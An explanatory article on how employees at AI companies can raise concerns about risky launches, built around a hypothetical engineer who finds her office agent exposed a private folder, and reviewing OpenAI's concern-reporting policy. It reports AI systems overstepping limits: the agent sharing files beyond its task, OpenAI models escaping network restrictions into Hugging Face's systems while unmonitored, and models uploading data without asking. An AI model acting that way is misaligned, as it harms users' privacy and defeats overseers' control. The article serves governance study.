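# Internal channels for employees to raise concerns about risky projects at AI companies

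## What internal channels are and why project builders matter to them

An internal channel is any route inside a company for employees to raise concerns, from a talk with a manager to an anonymous hotline. Most large companies have several, set up mainly to catch fraud, harassment and breaches of the law. Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also need them for cases where an employee believes a model or product is going to hurt people, even though nobody has committed fraud, harassed anyone or broken the law. The employees who built the model or product often have the best grounds for that belief.

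### The routes, by distance from the project

The channel closest to the project is discussion within the team, such as a comment on a piece of code, a message in the project's chat or an objection in a planning meeting. The manager is next, and can move people and deadlines but is usually responsible for the same launch. The launch or safety review group is further from the project. It examines a model or product before release and recommends approval, changes or delay. The compliance office is further still. Its staff check that the company obeys the law and its own rules, and they normally have no stake in any one product. Employees can also report anonymously through a hotline, by phone or web form. A board committee is the furthest from the project, and its members supervise the executives rather than work for them.

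People further from a project are more independent of it but understand it less. A teammate can grasp in five minutes a flaw that a compliance officer would need an afternoon to follow, but after a year on the product, the teammate is also less impartial. Directors have little at stake in a particular launch, but they know little about it, and most of what they know comes from the managers they supervise. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) makes this point about AI developers in particular, and proposes a unit that reports directly to the board and tells it how far to trust management's account of the risks. According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), most big technology companies already had an internal audit team, but these teams often neglected AI's dangers to society.

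The ordering is approximate. Reports to a hotline and to the compliance office often go to the same people, as they do under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), even though a hotline seems more distant. The hotline does give the caller more protection.

Three terms are easy to confuse. Raising a concern means telling anyone inside the company who might do something about it. Escalation means that the employee, or whoever received the concern, passes it to someone with more authority. Whistleblowing, in the narrow sense, means taking the matter to an outside body such as a regulator. Many companies and campaigners also use the term for internal reports, so a "whistleblowing policy" is often a document about hotlines and compliance offices.

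People who report concerns outside their organisation have usually tried to raise them inside first. *AI Companies*, a campaign page from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, cites the 2021 report of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme. In that report, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter within their organisations. The figure covers only people whose tips about financial wrongdoing led to awards. It leaves out everyone who tried inside, got no result and gave up, and it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

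### Who decides whether a launch goes ahead

A concern can affect a launch only if it reaches someone who can stop or change the launch. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with one colleague. Both companies describe how this decision is made in their safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing and limiting dangerous models.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, staff write up a model's test results in one report and the planned protections in another. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the protections are good enough. The panel makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk, and can do so without the panel's participation. The company's leadership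 also appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers back to the same arrangement. The arrangement may not last, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company considers the framework a poor fit for the systems it now builds.

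Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each release. In-house experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, receive both the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and, based on it, what the company will develop or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear of the decision afterwards, but they must explicitly approve it if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

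Those written reports matter to an employee with a concern because the people who decide learn about the project largely through them. A danger that the tests missed won't be in the report unless somebody adds it. Anthropic sends the internal criticism along with the draft, which in effect creates another channel to the company's top decision-makers without anybody having to file a complaint.

Many products never get this far, though. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and to significant changes in how it deploys an existing model. The dangers it tracks are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risks and handles other harms elsewhere. A tool that uses an existing model to process invoices could fall outside both frameworks,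 in which case the company would decide through whatever ordinary launch review it runs.

### Why insiders often know first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most of what the public learns about an AI developer's practices comes from the developer's own choice of what to disclose. Independent testing fills only part of the gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, whereas much of the danger depends on how the company runs its models internally: what its AI agents have permission to do, what monitors them, and whether anyone reads the alerts.

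Their main example is an incident from 2026. During internal testing, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. People working on the system could have noticed that it was unmonitored, but an outside evaluator sending it test questions could not.

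Insiders can still miss problems, however. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's own staff had missed while working alongside those systems. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company, because access is necessary and a fresh eye helps. Even these assessors see less than staff do. When METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly.

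### Lawful risk

A lawful risk is a danger that breaks no law or company rule. Such risks are common in AI, and they are the hardest kind of concern for an internal channel to handle.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may be dangerous and plainly breaks the company's promise, but it may not violate any existing law. Whistleblower protections across many sectors centre on violations of law, so an employee who reports the breach may not be protected. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the same problem in an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wrote that ordinary protections deal with illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI, a legal research institute).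 Legislators have since begun to regulate the catastrophic risks in that group. An employee's position is weaker still when everyone followed company procedure but the procedure missed a lawful risk, because there is no broken protocol to point to.

A channel built for fraud or harassment handles concerns about lawful but risky projects badly. Its investigators try to establish who did what and whether it broke a rule. They collect documents, interview witnesses and, if the complaint holds up, recommend discipline. With a lawful risk, there may be no culprit, and the evidence is a forecast of what harm a system will probably do, how often and to whom. Engineers are needed to judge that forecast. The remedy is a redesign, a new test or a later launch date, which a compliance officer usually can't order. An investigation can also take weeks, while the launch may be days away. If investigators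 correctly find no violation, they will close the case even though the danger remains.

A channel could also assess concerns by how serious and how likely the danger is. Some older whistleblower laws protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and LawAI notes that this protection depends on the same two factors. One US statute, for instance, requires a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It doesn't matter whether the company broke its own policy, which is sensible because a test based on company policy would reward companies for promising little. Judging severity and likelihood would serve an internal channel better than looking for violations, but it is also much harder, and the person who can do it best is usually on the project.

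### The builder's position

An intrapreneur is an employee who starts and drives a new project inside an existing company. A project champion argues for a project, wins resources for it and becomes identified with its success. They are often the same person, though a senior manager can champion a project that a junior engineer started. Management researchers have studied champions for decades, mostly for their role in getting new products built.

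People who champion a project pose a problem for internal channels because they know its risks best and have the strongest reason to play them down. Their promotion and reputation may depend on the launch, as may the jobs of colleagues they recruited. Even an honest champion who has spent a year answering objections may dismiss the next one out of habit.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company proposes an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to do office work in customers' email, calendars and shared files. She argues for it for a year, gets a team of six and a launch date, and leads the work herself. A week before launch, she reads the logs of a trial run in which the agent was asked to send a client one document. She sees that it opened the whole private folder to anyone with the link, because that was the quickest way to finish the task.

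She goes back to the safety test, which covers deleting files, moving money and sending messages in the user's name, but not changing who can see what. Her own team wrote the list and the launch reviewers approved it, so the product passed every test the company requires. She finds two more such cases in about a hundred trial runs, which could mean a rare nuisance or thousands of exposed folders in the first month. Nobody else has read the logs. A proper test and a fix would take about three weeks. Launching on time would break no company rule and no law she knows of, and the company's safety framework probably doesn't cover this, since nothing here resembles a bioweapon or an escaped model.

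Her options are these:

- Launch on schedule, say nothing, and add the missing test afterwards.
- Try to patch the fault quietly within the week.
- Tell the team and her manager, who also want the launch.
- Go back to the launch review and ask for a delay, or for a release with file sharing switched off.
- Report it to the compliance office, where the first question may be which rule somebody broke.
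- Use the anonymous hotline, although so few people could have found the fault that her name would be easy to guess.
- Write to a board committee, if she can find out how, about what may turn out to be a small bug.
- Take it to a regulator or, if the company hosts one, an embedded assessor.

The first two leave the decision to her. The others give at least part of it to someone who knows less about the agent than she does, and most of them could delay the launch. A tester from another team who found the same logs would have less to lose by speaking up, but would find it harder to show that three bad runs in a hundred justified a three-week delay.

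There are four views on where she should take her concern. The first is that the engineer herself has the duty to deal with it, because builders who are free to act should also answer for the risks of what they build. The second is that she should raise it with colleagues and managers in ordinary discussion, where people understand the problem and can still fix it. The third is that people with a stake in the launch probably won't weigh the concern fairly, so she needs a dedicated channel run by people independent of the project. The fourth is that she can't rely on any of these internal routes unless she also has an external one to use if they fail.

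## Builders who are free to act and answer for the risks

The engineer who found the exposed folders knows more about the fault than anyone she could report it to. She can probably guess which customers keep contracts or salary lists in shared folders. Her report will only summarize what she knows, and each person who passes it on will shorten it further. This loss of information is the main argument for leaving responsibility for the risk with the people who build the product.

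She can also act at once, whereas a review group would first have to meet. This afternoon she can set aside her other work, disable the sharing function in the test version and start writing the missing test.

People tend to take care of things they will have to answer for. A separate risk office can weaken that habit, because builders may come to see risk as the office's job. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found signs of this at technology companies. Some product teams saw ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of the work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. Although builders are there from the first day, teams tended to consult the ethics staff late, often after training a model, when there was little time to change course.

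On this view, engineers should be free to act and should also have to answer for the risks. An engineer who never has to explain her decisions may ship whatever she likes. But if she takes the blame without being able to change the launch date, she has good reason to keep quiet.

### Where the idea comes from

Management researchers came to this view while studying a different problem, why large organisations reject good inventions. In *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (1963), a *Harvard Business Review* article, Donald Schön examined why inventors struggled to sell truly new products to the US military, and why military and business organisations resisted innovation. He concluded that a new idea needs a champion. *Product Champion Who Makes the Implementation of Innovative Ideas*, a Japanese review of the later research, reports that he defined a champion as a person with authority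 and standing who knows how to use the company's informal system, and whose influence extends beyond one specialism. This definition has little to do with inventing and mostly describes someone who can get an organisation to do something it would rather not do.

Robert Burgelman's 1983 research showed how this works inside a company. He studied six new ventures at one large, diversified US technology firm, which he calls GAMMA, and interviewed 61 people. In *Managing the Internal Corporate Venturing Process*, his retelling for managers, the ventures start with first-level supervisors in the research department, who thought their ideas fell outside the company's current strategy. They soon got stuck because managers would fund a project only after somebody had shown that it worked, and showing that took funds. Champions got around this by "bootlegging", working on the project unofficially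 with whatever they could scrounge. Their managers often knew, and one said he encouraged it and told staff to "come back [for support] when they have results".

Top managers at GAMMA could judge the main business reliably but were much less able to judge a new one. Small ventures were also hard to assess and seemed hardly worth their time. In a companion paper, *Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management*, Burgelman argued that a firm needs both variety from initiatives at the operating level and order from an overall strategy. He argued that middle managers play a crucial part in handling the variety.

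Gifford Pinchot, a consultant, named such employees "intrapreneurs" and brought them a much wider audience with his book *Intrapreneuring* (1985). He also made a more sweeping claim in Fortune's *Will your company back your new business idea* (2012), crediting almost every game-changing invention to "a passionate person pushing it through despite others' efforts to kill it".

Schön, Burgelman and Pinchot all worried that a good project would die. The engineer has nearly the opposite problem, since her project is a week from launch and everyone around her wants it to go ahead. But Burgelman's observation about senior managers still applies to her case. If they can't tell whether a new venture will make money, they will probably struggle to tell whether it will hurt anyone.

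### What empowerment means

*Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace* (Spreitzer, 1995) defines empowerment as a form of motivation made up of four beliefs about one's job. Meaning is the fit between the work and a person's own values. Competence is confidence in being able to do the work. Self-determination is control over how to do it, and impact is the belief that one's work affects what happens in the organisation. Spreitzer tested a measure of these beliefs on two samples and found support for treating the four as distinct parts of empowerment. Someone who lacks one of them will feel less empowered, even if the other three are strong.

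For the engineer, meaning would include caring whether strangers can open a customer's files as well as whether the agent ships. She would need competence in testing permissions, which is a different skill from building an agent. Self-determination would let her put two people on the fix without asking anyone. Impact is the most doubtful of the four. If she expects the launch to go ahead whatever she finds, she may well stop reading logs.

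All four are beliefs, however, and an engineer can feel competent to judge a privacy risk and still be bad at it. Spreitzer's *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace* links empowerment moderately to managerial effectiveness and innovative behaviour, which are different from catching dangers.

Hornsby, Kuratko and Zahra (2002) developed a questionnaire for middle managers about five conditions in a company that encourage employees to start new projects: management support, discretion over one's work, rewards, available time and organisational boundaries.

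The engineer has had management support for a year, but only for launching, and she will find out how far it goes when she asks for three more weeks. Her discretion depends on whether she can change the release plan herself and whether the company tolerates honest mistakes. She lacks time most of all, with one week left for three weeks of work. Boundaries concern how clearly the company has said what it expects of her and how it will evaluate the result, and the company has left a gap here because no test covers file permissions. Rewards may matter more than the other four factors combined, because if her promotion depends on shipping, more discretion just makes it easier for her to ship.

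The questionnaire measures how well a company supports people who push new projects, so a high score is weak evidence of safety. A company could score well on all five parts and still give those people strong reasons to launch on schedule.

### What champions are like

*Champions of Technological Innovation* (Howell and Higgins, 1990) tested whether champions differ from other capable employees by comparing 25 champions with 25 matched non-champions. Questionnaires and interviews covered their personalities, leadership and ways of influencing people. The champions were more innovative and more willing to take risks. They relied more on transformational leadership, which means winning people over with a vision of what the work could achieve. They also tried to influence others more often and used a wider range of tactics.

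The study covered only fifty people and took no measurements before the champions took up their projects, so it can't show whether bold people become champions or championing makes people bolder. Either way, the person who knows most about a new project is likely to be comfortable with risk and good at persuading others. If the engineer is like this, she has a better chance than most of winning a three-week delay, but she would also be unusually good at convincing everyone, including herself, that three bad runs in a hundred are nothing to worry about.

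Champions don't seem to pick their projects especially well, either. In *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior*, Markham (2000) found that they secured resources for research projects and protected them from termination, but were equally likely to support strong and weak ones. "Antagonists", colleagues who opposed a project in a friendly way, did not appear to affect its resources or whether the company ended it. A company that relies on argument between the two sides to expose a bad project may therefore continue the project despite the objections.

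Researchers have mostly studied what helps innovation champions succeed. Eckhardt and Wagner, who reviewed 85 articles on the subject, note that few studies examine champions' negative characteristics. This literature's admiring tone may come partly from the questions researchers chose to ask.

Lawless and Price take a more hopeful view of the role in *An Agency Perspective on New Technology Champions*. They note that most research treats champions as allies of a new technology who must overcome slow or reluctant users, and they propose treating champions as agents of those users instead. Their users are colleagues inside the organisation, but the idea extends easily to customers. The engineer would then be working on behalf of the people whose folders are open, and reporting the fault would be part of her job as a champion. The proposal only changes how the role is understood, though, so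 her promotion would still depend on the launch.

### Working out of sight

Pinchot's advice to intrapreneurs makes the builder's freedom harder to defend. His ten commandments circulate in several versions. In the blunt version that Casnocha (2009) reproduces in *The Intrapreneur's 10 Commandments*, Pinchot tells intrapreneurs to "work underground as long as you can", because publicity sets off the "corporate immune mechanism". He also tells them to get around any orders meant to stop their dream, and to remember that it is easier to ask for forgiveness than permission. According to Time's *Here Come the Intrapreneurs*, the instruction to get around orders was among the first two in Pinchot's book. A gentler version, in the University of Minnesota Libraries textbook chapter *From Entrepreneurship to Intrapreneurship*, begins with doing any job the project needs and sharing credit wisely,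 but keeps the line about forgiveness.

This was sensible advice for the supervisors at GAMMA, because someone who asked too early would probably be refused by a manager who couldn't judge the idea. But asking for permission also gives other people a chance to look at the project. If the engineer asks for access to customer files, a privacy specialist may want to know what the agent will do with them. If she asks for money, her manager may ask what could go wrong. An intrapreneur who avoids these conversations avoids hearing good reasons to stop a project as well as bad ones.

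Forgiveness also has to come from whoever was harmed. A company can forgive an employee for spending part of the research budget on an idea that failed, but it can't forgive her on behalf of a customer whose salary list was open to anyone with the link.

One of the engineer's options was to patch the fault quietly within the week, which is Pinchot's advice applied to a defect. No customer is harmed if the patch works, but if it only partly works, nobody else knows to watch for problems. Either way, the launch reviewers never learn that their list of tests leaves out file permissions, so the next team's agent can pass the same tests with the same fault.

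Kuratko and Goldsby take up the ethical side of this behaviour in *Corporate Entrepreneurs or Rogue Middle Managers* (2004). Employees who push new ventures past internal obstacles, they write, can walk "a fine line between clever resourcefulness and outright rule breaking". They put much of the blame on the obstacles, since middle managers who want to innovate in an unsupportive company may feel they have to cheat. Their recommendations follow from that:

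- Give employees flexibility and room to take initiative and risks.
- Remove the barriers that set a manager's project against the organisation, so that there is less need to behave unethically.
- Add ethics to the training of corporate entrepreneurs, covering both compliance with rules and the company's values.

Those safeguards would probably have helped at GAMMA, where people hid their work because asking openly got them nowhere. They would do less for the engineer, because nobody is blocking her project. The only barrier left is the safety work itself, and a company that took the second recommendation too literally might remove that too. Training on rules wouldn't help her, because launching on time would break none. Training on values might, if it led her to think about the customers, but she would still be deciding alone and with a great deal to lose from a delay.

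Some later writers on innovation have given up on the lone intrapreneur. *Beyond the Champion*, by O'Connor, Corbett and Peters, draws on more than 600 interviews with innovators at large companies. According to Babson Thought & Action, a Babson College publication, they concluded that healthy organisations can't rely on "lone-wolf intrapreneurs" alone. Their reasons concerned innovation rather than ethics, but a project that several people run is also harder to hide.

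### Answering for the decision or for the result

"Answering for the risks" can mean two things. Under process accountability, people have to justify how they made a decision, whatever its result. Under outcome accountability, others judge them by whether the project succeeded.

Suppose the company judges the engineer only on outcomes. If she launches on time and nobody notices an open folder, she looks good, even though she risked other people's files. If she delays, she misses her date and can't prove that the delay prevented anything. When a fault is rare, launching will usually turn out well for her. Under process accountability, she would have to explain which tests she ran, what she saw in the logs and why she judged the product ready. Ignoring three bad runs would count against her even if no customer ever complained.

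Process accountability has a weakness too. The engineer could hand over a flawless, accurate record of the agent passing every test the company requires, but someone would still have to know enough to ask about tests it doesn't require. Psychologists have also tested how far this kind of accountability changes the behaviour of people already committed to a project.

GAMMA judged its venture managers mainly by results, and their credibility largely determined whether top management kept funding a venture. Each venture had to grow fast enough to suggest that it could become a $50 million to $100 million business within five to ten years. Burgelman found that this pressure led the team at an environmental systems venture to start selling its product before it had finished improving it. The team then spent its resources on costly repairs to systems it had already sold, and after a quick rise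 the venture collapsed. A medical equipment venture doubled in size every year, but after about five years the new products it needed turned out to be flawed. GAMMA eventually removed both managers, so they did answer for the results, but too late to help the customers or the company.

Colleagues often saw the trouble coming. One middle manager said of a venture manager who had built a business from nothing to about $30 million and then struggled to manage it, "For almost two years, we knew that there were problems". Nobody dealt with the problems in time, partly because the only real reward GAMMA offered its entrepreneurs was running the business once it was big enough. The middle manager thought the company should have given the man money, time off and a new assignment much earlier. Burgelman recommended a similar safety net for champions, along with rewards for finding and solving problems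 as well as for growth. Rewarding someone for finding a problem is close to process accountability, because the reward doesn't depend on how the venture turns out.

His evidence comes from a single company several decades ago, and the flaws he describes are commercial failures more than safety hazards. But an AI product team with a fixed launch date and a growth target faces much the same incentives as the environmental venture did.

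### Whether builders look for harm

Some builders don't look for the dangers in their own work, although the argument from knowledge assumes that they do. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a technology organisation that was trying to spread responsible AI (RAI), the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. In 2023 the researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings of its governance and project teams, and interviewed staff from both. The governance team had written templates, workflows and training, but most of the data scientists ignored them. One filled in only the section on data sources, which she needed for her immediate task, and skipped those on fairness and validation. One team completed the templates afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied.

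As an alternative to more paperwork, Nahar and colleagues then used a language model to write short stories about surprising and severe harms that a person's own system might cause. They tested the stories with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. Those who read the stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary examples, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm. This gives some support to leaving responsibility for risk with builders, because it suggests that they can see the dangers once they believe the question concerns them. However, listing harms in a study session doesn't show that they would delay a launch.

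Staff need the expertise to recognise a risk as well as the willingness to act on it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people doing responsible AI work, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies found that even staff responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise. In one case, data scientists relied too heavily on charts from a tool meant to explain a model's behaviour, and talked themselves into accepting results that should have looked suspicious. Building a model doesn't by itself teach someone how it might treat different groups unfairly. The engineer's case is easier because a log showing that a private folder was opened to the public needs little interpretation.

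People at the companies building the most advanced models do seem to talk about danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with researchers in companies and universities. All the participants from leading AI companies described regular internal discussions about AI systems that help to improve AI. One was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and encourage staff to think about them. Academics reported much less interest. But AI that improves itself is among the most famous risks in the field, and leaders can discuss it without postponing anything. It would be a harder test of their openness if an employee reported a mundane fault in file permissions a week before launch, when fixing it could cause a delay.

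### Employees who champion safety

Many technology companies also employ people whose job is to push for safer or fairer products. They need the same skills as any project champion, but use them to ask for changes that may slow a product down. Ali and colleagues call these people "ethics entrepreneurs".

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former AI ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore have missed the people with most to fear, and people with a grievance may have been keener to talk.

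Colleagues were mostly friendly to the interviewees and said they wanted to help, but pointed out that they had to get to launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and leadership set launch dates with investors in mind. Companies rewarded staff for improving measures such as revenue or monthly users, but the ethics staff had no comparable measure. One intern had to find evidence that slowing the product down would cost the company less than the harm the product was causing, and he never saw anyone succeed. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

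So they learned to persuade product teams. One woman rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with them and said she was there to help them make a better product. Another interviewee worked out in advance who had the most influence on each team, so that those people would be in the room when he presented his results. Both fit Howell and Higgins's description of champions.

However, ethics workers faced a different personal risk from project champions, who have a product to show when they succeed. An ethics worker's success may mean a late launch and a prevented harm, and the prevented harm is unlikely to appear in a performance review. One interviewee said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky because the company's process had no place for it. Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the one who would find a serious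 problem near launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Many participants said the pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised backgrounds, who often felt the strongest duty to speak up.

A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process. Teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to review and approve any use that the assessment marked as sensitive. These interviewees generally liked the process. Someone with a concern no longer had to depend on charm or a product manager's goodwill to be heard.

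The interviews are now several years old, and they mostly concern fairness in ordinary products. More recent evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who find that responsible AI has moved from the efforts of individual advocates towards formal roles and routine procedures, especially since 2023. Some companies have set up oversight boards, and a few include good safety documentation in their performance targets. Yet more than 120 of their 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. That count covers every year since 2019, so it can't show on its own that nothing has improved, but the same complaint recurs in papers from 2024 and 2025. Teams are short of staff, and people burn out from doing work beyond their formal roles. Leaders resist proposals that would cost money or delay a launch. Startups find it hardest to make room for the work.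 In some of the studies, practitioners said that colleagues had seen these conditions and chosen to work on something else.

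## Ordinary discussion first: OpenAI's policy

In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best discussed in the ordinary course of research, product development, launches and policy meetings. The engineer could therefore take the logs to the next launch meeting for her colleagues to debate, instead of deciding alone or filing a complaint. OpenAI keeps a formal route as a backup.

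The company's main reason is that judging a safety concern is a "high context endeavor". To decide whether three exposed folders in about a hundred trial runs should delay a launch, someone has to know how the agent chooses its steps, how closely the trial resembled real use, and whether the file service would have warned the customer. The engineer's colleagues already know most of this, and a compliance officer would have to ask them.

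OpenAI also expects its experts to disagree in good faith. It asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If they did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That seems fair, since somebody will probably think any close launch decision reckless or timid. If every lost argument led to an investigation, people might take technical objections as accusations and raise fewer of them.

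Ordinary discussion can also start early. According to The Next Web, OpenAI placed its safety staff inside its research organisation so that they would take part in decisions about a model from the start, not only at a final checkpoint. That could reduce the late consultation that Ali and colleagues found. Critics of the move replied that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

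### Misconduct and safety concerns

The policy applies to everyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors, and distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The definition covers risks even when nobody has broken a law or company policy. OpenAI's examples include weak monitoring, gaps in the launch process and features that could enable privacy violations.

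OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI (2026) says it introduced in April 2024. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigator. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to find out whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and agrees with the appropriate manager on the outcome and any discipline.

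Whoever made the report should get an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the case involved retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the case. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations.

For safety concerns, OpenAI instead asks staff to report formally when discussion isn't dealing with the concern, although they may do so at any time. Reports go to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. Compliance then reviews the concern with "relevant subject matter experts" to try to determine whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information.

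They may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that already involves the appropriate people, and take no further action. Otherwise they can escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and is meant to help the company make better safety decisions by giving staff another way to contribute.

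In effect, Compliance checks how the company reached a decision and doesn't rule on whether the product is safe. This is a mild form of process accountability. It suits a team with few engineers, because such a team can more easily find out whether the launch reviewers saw a set of logs than judge what the logs mean. But well-informed people with the proper authority can still make a bad decision, and this kind of review may let it stand.

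Someone with a safety concern also gets fewer assurances than someone reporting misconduct. OpenAI promises to say when the review has ended, but it sets no deadline for acknowledging the concern or giving an update, and it doesn't mention checking the experts for conflicts of interest.

Employees could also have trouble telling which of the two categories a concern belongs to. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework among the safety concerns. An employee who notices that a team skipped a required test usually can't tell whether the team did so intentionally. Yet that could determine whether the report leads to an investigation with deadlines or a review without any.

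### What changed from 2024

OpenAI's policy was three pages long in October 2024, compared with thirteen now. The older version covered AI safety only where someone had violated a law, regulation or company policy. OpenAI told staff to refer concerns about business or policy choices, including launches, to the teams responsible for them. The engineer would have had to go back to the people who were about to launch. OpenAI set no timelines, and offered feedback only "on a case-by-case basis" to people who gave their names.

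Under the 2026 version, an employee whose colleagues have already said no can get a review that Compliance coordinates and that may reach the board. This version also omits an earlier request that employees not conduct their own review or investigation. That request could have discouraged the engineer from reading more logs after reporting the first bad run.

The 2024 policy also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the Integrity Line anonymously, a ban the 2026 policy doesn't repeat. In the 2026 policy, OpenAI says it has no way to access the metadata that would identify such a person. That would do little to protect the engineer, whose report could be traced from its contents because nobody else has read the logs.

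### Where the engineer's concern would go

Suppose the engineer works under the 2026 policy. As far as she knows, nobody has committed misconduct, so she starts by showing the logs to her team and her manager. OpenAI expects managers to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly. The launch reviewers might see the gap in their tests and agree to release the agent with file sharing switched off, which would solve the problem in an afternoon without her filing anything.

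If her manager tells her to launch and add the test later, the engineer can go to Compliance, which then needs an expert on how this agent handles file permissions. She is the best expert, followed by her team, who want the launch, and the reviewers who approved the incomplete list of tests. Compliance could ask someone who builds other agents, but the policy doesn't require it to.

Even for catastrophic risks, it may be unclear whom Compliance should ask. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored those risks, and reassigned the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

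When Compliance asks whether the right people have sufficient information, it should conclude that they don't, because the launch reviewers approved the agent without seeing the logs. Compliance could send them the logs, which might be enough. The policy works best in cases like this, when decision-makers lack a fact that someone else in the company has.

But the reviewers might read the logs, decide that three bad runs in a hundred are tolerable and keep the launch date. Compliance could then close the matter, because the right people would have made an informed decision. It could also escalate to senior leadership, but the policy gives it no power to order a delay. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee seem less likely to take up a fault in file sharing, since they deal mainly with much larger dangers.

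The engineer might hear only that the review has ended. OpenAI says Compliance communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate", and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction. The policy also has no rule that pauses a launch during a review, so the agent could reach customers before she gets an answer.

OpenAI describes a firmer response once something has gone wrong. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee escalation as one way to detect a possible safety incident. Response teams then investigate the incident's root cause, scope and impact, and act to contain it. If the agent had already exposed a real customer's folder, the engineer might get the full investigation she couldn't get a week before launch.

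Since September 2026, she would have had another option. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, which broadly means a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose an incident can escalate to senior leadership.

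The six incidents that OpenAI disclosed at the time included models uploading data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user, which is close to what the engineer's agent did. This process would give her the deadlines that the January policy lacks, but they apply to what OpenAI tells the public, so the agent could still launch on schedule.

### How outsiders assess the policy

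AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment published two weeks after the policy, found that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. AIWI had worried about the Legal team's role in the 2024 system because company lawyers have to protect the company, so it welcomed the larger role for Compliance. It also approved of the separate category for safety concerns and called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's.

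AIWI had discussed its criticisms of the 2024 version with OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived, so it's hard to know how much they influenced the revision.

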